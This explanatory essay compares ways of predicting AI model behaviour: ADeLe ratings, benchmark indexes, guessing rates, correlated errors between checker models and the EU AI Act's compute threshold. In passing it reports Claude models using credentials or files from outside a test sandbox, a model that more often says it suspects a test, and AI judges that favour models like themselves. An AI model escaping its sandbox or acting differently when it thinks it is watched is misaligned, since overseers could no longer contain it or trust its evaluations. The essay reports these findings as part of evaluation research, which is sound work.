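To measure a model's ability on one scale, they plot its success rate against the level of the questions and take the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. At each level they use only questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a failure on a logic question is less likely to come from not knowing enough chemistry. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

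Profiles of this kind can distinguish models with similar scores. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, Llama 3.1 405B answered 68%, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs answered 70%. Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models that reason at length did better at logic, maths and picking out relevant information. If these three fit the pattern, the Qwen model would be a good choice for logic puzzles but a bad one for a history quiz.

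### How well the ratings predict success

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest uses a question's ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that work from the question's text. One uses embeddings of the words, and the other is a small Llama model fine-tuned for the task.

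The table gives each predictor's AUC, which measures how well it separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. A predictor that guesses at random scores 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ADeLe ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
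| Atypicality, volume and guessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Model's average accuracy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama predicts as well as the ratings, but the ratings gain an advantage as the questions become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the embeddings are slightly worse than guessing. The ratings also give more realistic probabilities. On new benchmarks, their predicted chance of success differed from the actual success rate by 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Once the ratings exist, training the forest takes four seconds on a laptop, while training the fine-tuned Llama takes 300 hours on a graphics processor.

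In its announcement *ADeLe*, Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed on new tasks. This figure seems to be an AUC. In the 2025 paper, the AUC for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. An AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean 88% of forecasts are right. Someone who always predicted success for GPT-4o would be right 71% of the time.

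The table only weakly supports the idea that intelligence has 18 parts. Six of the ratings predict results on new benchmarks nearly as well as the full set, and three that have little to do with ability still predict much better than chance. In an essay recommending the method, the ADeLe Team accepts that the initial choice of scales matters little if researchers then test which scales predict a model's results.

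ADeLe reports an ability profile for each model, but its random forest doesn't use that profile to make predictions. Instead, the forest learns directly from the model's successes and failures on thousands of rated questions. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence for describing *questions* on several scales, but weaker evidence for describing *models* that way. A sharper test would be to predict a new model's results on particular questions twice, once from its profile and once from its overall score, using the same question ratings both times.

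The method worked less well for the strongest models. The AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail, and suggest adding a second set of rules for levels 5 to 10. The problem must be worse for the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than o1.

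Even so, forecasts for individual questions can be useful. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe using the ratings to predict risk before a model starts to answer. A company could then send the riskiest questions to a person or a different model.

### What one index predicts about a new benchmark

ADeLe estimates which questions a given model will get right, while a composite index estimates which models will do better on a given test. ADeLe's AUC can't be compared with an index's correlation, because a predictor could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

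Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks give a rough idea of how well an index should do. Suppose that all 17 benchmarks in its comparison had the median rank correlation of 0.73 with one another and that scores followed a bell curve. The ordinary correlation r would then be about 0.75. The correlation between one benchmark and the average of K others is

r√K / √(1 + (K − 1)r),

which is 0.85 for K = 16. An average of 16 benchmarks would therefore put a random pair of models in the right order on the seventeenth about 83% of the time. A single benchmark would manage 77%. These are good results for such a cheap method, though the models range over several years, and the figure would be lower for two that came out in the same month.

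Using more dimensions can improve on the predictions of a single score, as the four-ability version of Epoch's formula did when the sample included people. When two leading models have similar overall scores, a second dimension like Claudiness may determine which is better for the job. Similarity between models also gives some information about ability. PhyloLM used it to predict benchmark scores, though model size or a headline score might predict them as well.

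The ADeLe Team object that the scales produced by indexes and factor analysis depend on which models and benchmarks are sampled, so they shift every few months. They also object that factor analysis can find only abilities on which models differ. If every model in a sample can read English, reading won't appear as a factor, however important it is for the task. Both objections are correct but matter little to someone choosing among current models. That buyer wants to know how the models differ, and an ability they all share can't affect the choice.

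The objections matter more to someone deciding whether to use AI for a task at all. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one. A model can therefore rank first on an index and still not be good enough for the task. The buyer needs to know how hard the task is, which the model's rank doesn't show.

### Safety tests that followed capability

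In 2024, a single capability score seemed to predict much of what people called safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed this score for each model as the first principal component of its results on standard ability benchmarks, then correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Results rose with capability on many of these, including ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They did not on others, such as MACHIAVELLI, which counts unethical choices in text adventure games.

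A model that knows more naturally repeats fewer misconceptions, so a developer could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by making it larger and report the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and recommended safety tests whose scores don't simply rise with capability.

Later work has confirmed this for some tests, including BBQ, the social bias test that Desai and colleagues found tracks reasoning more closely than other bias measures do.

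Guessing has to be measured separately. Most knowledge tests give a mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by attempting every question. Artificial Analysis (2025) objected to this incentive when it launched AA-Omniscience, which penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. The launch version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly. The current version has 3,000 questions. The guessing rate is calculated only from the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so a model can't lower it simply by knowing more.

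### Guessing among the leading models

The table shows guessing rates from autumn 2026 beside scores on the Intelligence Index, all for the models' highest effort settings. The figures come from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are calculated from the gaps the firm reports between them and other models. Argon's score is from October and the others are from November, by which time Carbon had gained a point.

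| Model | Intelligence Index | Guesses when it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

The top three models are within three points on the index, but two of them guess at least half the time and the third guesses about one time in nine. In late September, before Artificial Analysis revised its index, its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score of 53. On the updated guessing test a month later, Argon guessed 4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra guessed 50% of the time.

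Guessing has so little weight in the index that cutting GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate from 59% to 4%, with no other change, would raise its score by less than three points. A reader of the index could not tell that rise from a small improvement in coding.

Guessing rates alone would also be a bad basis for choosing a model. Artificial Analysis's combined score for AA-Omniscience is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon scored 54, Opus 5.5 48 and Argon 46. From these scores and the guessing rates, we can work out what each model would do with 100 questions.

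| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 50 |

Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers, and Argon gives the fewest wrong ones. Suppose a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. Carbon's total is then 58 − 4.6c and Argon's is 48 − 2.1c, so Argon scores higher than Carbon once c is above about 4. Opus 5.5 is the best of the three only if c is below about 0.6, which might be true for a programmer whose tests catch mistakes automatically. On a medical information line, a wrong answer could easily do more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon would then be the best choice, even though it has the lowest index score in the first table.

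This calculation needs each model's accuracy and guessing rate, plus one number from the buyer. No single score fixed in advance could have given all three rankings. The profile works here because somebody measured the relevant behaviour, but inferring other kinds of honesty from the guessing rate would be risky. In the study by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, the AI detectors associated invented quotes with Gemini, not GPT. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different tasks and not always the same models, but they are a reason not to treat honesty as a single trait that one test can measure.

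### What a family name predicts

A model's developer would have been a good predictor of its result in the guessing table. Google's two models guess 4% and 11% of the time, while the models from Anthropic and OpenAI guess 50% to 59% of the time. Someone who had seen only Argon's result could have predicted that Carbon, also from Google, would be unusually cautious.

The same method of judging a model by its predecessor would have failed for OpenAI a few weeks earlier. GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time on the version of the test then in use, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, guessed 92% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The guessing rate of Google's models has also changed, since Argon improved on earlier Gemini models partly by guessing less.

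A more specific model name doesn't necessarily predict behaviour better. Anthropic tests whether its models respect limits by running them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, and counting the scenarios in which they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported rates of 39% for Claude Mythos 5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to a different product line. Opus 5.5 would therefore have been a much better guide to Mythos 5.2's rate than Mythos 5, whose rate was about twelve times higher. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, so it may behave differently in real use.

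These cases are evidence against predicting a model's behaviour from its developer or product line, which are families only in the everyday sense. A behavioural family could include Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5. That grouping would count as a prediction only if a researcher had based it on other evidence, such as how the models handle ambiguous instructions, before looking at their sandbox rates.

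Conduct may change abruptly between releases, because a developer that has measured a fault and decided that it matters can train against it in the next version. The developer may leave the model's style and knowledge mostly alone. Family resemblance may therefore be worst at predicting the behaviours that buyers and developers care about most. Habits that nobody is trying to change, such as frequent use of certain words, should last longer. This fits Ko and colleagues' finding that a series keeps a recognisable style over several versions.

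### Choosing a second model to check the first

Companies often use one AI model to check another's work. The check fails if both models make the same mistake, because they will agree on the wrong answer. The case for grouping models by similarity is strongest here, because individual scores don't show how much two models' mistakes overlap. Two models that each score 90% could make identical mistakes or completely different ones.

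Kim and colleagues measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models, two leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Some agreement is natural even between unrelated models, because question writers try to make one or two wrong options tempting.

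Models that shared a developer or an architecture were more likely to agree on errors, so it is sensible to check a model's work with one from a different company. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. A buyer who picks the top two models on a leaderboard may therefore find that their errors are less independent than expected, even if the models come from different companies.

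Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and each question has m options, the agreement to expect from independent mistakes is

c₀ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

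The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same option. If the observed agreement is c, the similarity is

κ = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀).

This simple version applies to models that always give one definite answer. The full measure uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options.

If two models each score 80% on questions with four options and agree on 80% of them, c₀ is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653, and κ is 0.42. Two models that each score 95% would have the same κ if they agreed on 94.4% of the questions. The second pair agrees more often, but its mistakes are no more alike after accounting for accuracy. Goel and colleagues found that κ tends to rise as models become more capable, so the increase in agreement isn't due only to higher accuracy.

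Both groups also studied AI judges, which are models that mark other models' answers. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for how good those models are. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from its own developer, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. Some of the headline scores used to rank models come from AI judges, so this bias can affect the rankings.

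A checker's accuracy matters as well as its independence, as an invented example shows. A model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. Checker X is 95% accurate, but 40 of its 50 mistakes are on questions the first model also missed, and on 32 of those it gives the same wrong answer. Checker Y is only 85% accurate, but its mistakes are independent of the first model's. It misses 15 of the same 100 questions and gives the same wrong answer on 5. A person reviews every question on which the first model and the checker disagree. With X, that means reviewing 78 questions, which include 68 of the first model's 100 mistakes. With Y, it means reviewing 230 questions, which include 95 of them.

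| Checker | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (95% accurate, similar) | 68 | 32 | 10 |
| Y (85% accurate, independent) | 95 | 5 | 135 |

The weaker checker misses far fewer mistakes but sends the person nearly three times as many questions to review. A hospital might accept the extra reviews, but a company sorting customer emails probably wouldn't. A ranking by accuracy would have put X first for both.

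The most reliable way to choose a checker is to run a few candidates on a sample of the real work and count the mistakes each shares with the model being checked. Family labels can shorten the list of candidates, but accuracy also affects which mistakes models share, so two models from different families may still make the same ones. A family tree based on style or wording may help even less, because nobody has shown that models with similar prose make similar mistakes in, say, tax law.

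### A legal threshold based on computing power

Regulators also have to classify models, often before anyone has seen how they behave. The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These developers have to test the models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

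A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵. The model is nearly four times over the threshold.

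The practical case for a rule like this is strong. The developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, because it has to pay for the machines. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Calculating the computation takes very little work compared with testing a model for dangerous abilities. Two people with the same records should also reach about the same figure, while they could argue for months over whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Underperforming on a test doesn't lower a model's training computation either.

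The threshold is still a proxy for the Act's concern, capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It excludes some models that have such capabilities and includes some that don't. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 with relatively little further training, was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in early 2025. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in the ADeLe study matched Llama 3.1 405B in overall accuracy with about a sixth of the threshold, though it had the advantage of being trained on R1's answers. The Act's introduction says that computation used to generate training data should count, but here it adds little to the total.

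Such misses become more common as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and 2.8 × 10²³ in two. The threshold also excludes computation that a model uses while answering, although extra reasoning can make the same model much more capable. Conversely, an old or badly trained model can stay above the threshold long after better ones have overtaken it. Llama 3.1 405B is an example when compared with today's most advanced models.

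The Act has a way to correct these mistakes. A developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose a systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training computation, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
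- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

Annex XIII is a profile, so it could catch a model like R1 through its benchmark results, or a modest model through its enormous number of users. But it has no weights, so when the criteria conflict, the Commission has to use its judgement and be ready to defend it. The number of users is also unknown before release. And the seven criteria are not all independent, because computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training data.

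By the sufficiency condition, the threshold would be enough on its own only if the rest of Annex XIII added nothing to the prediction of risk, and DeepSeek's models show that it does add something. The threshold can still be useful without meeting that standard. It only determines which developers must investigate further, so a false alarm leads to some unnecessary testing. A miss is more serious, because the model may already be in wide use before anyone examines it. That is a reason to lower the threshold as methods improve, which the Act allows the Commission to do, or to routinely check the most capable models below it.

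Neither the threshold nor Annex XIII includes a direct measure of conduct. A model that left its sandbox in 39% of scenarios and one that did so in 3.1% could have the same computation, parameters and users, and the Act's presumption would apply equally to both. Only the testing that follows would show the difference.
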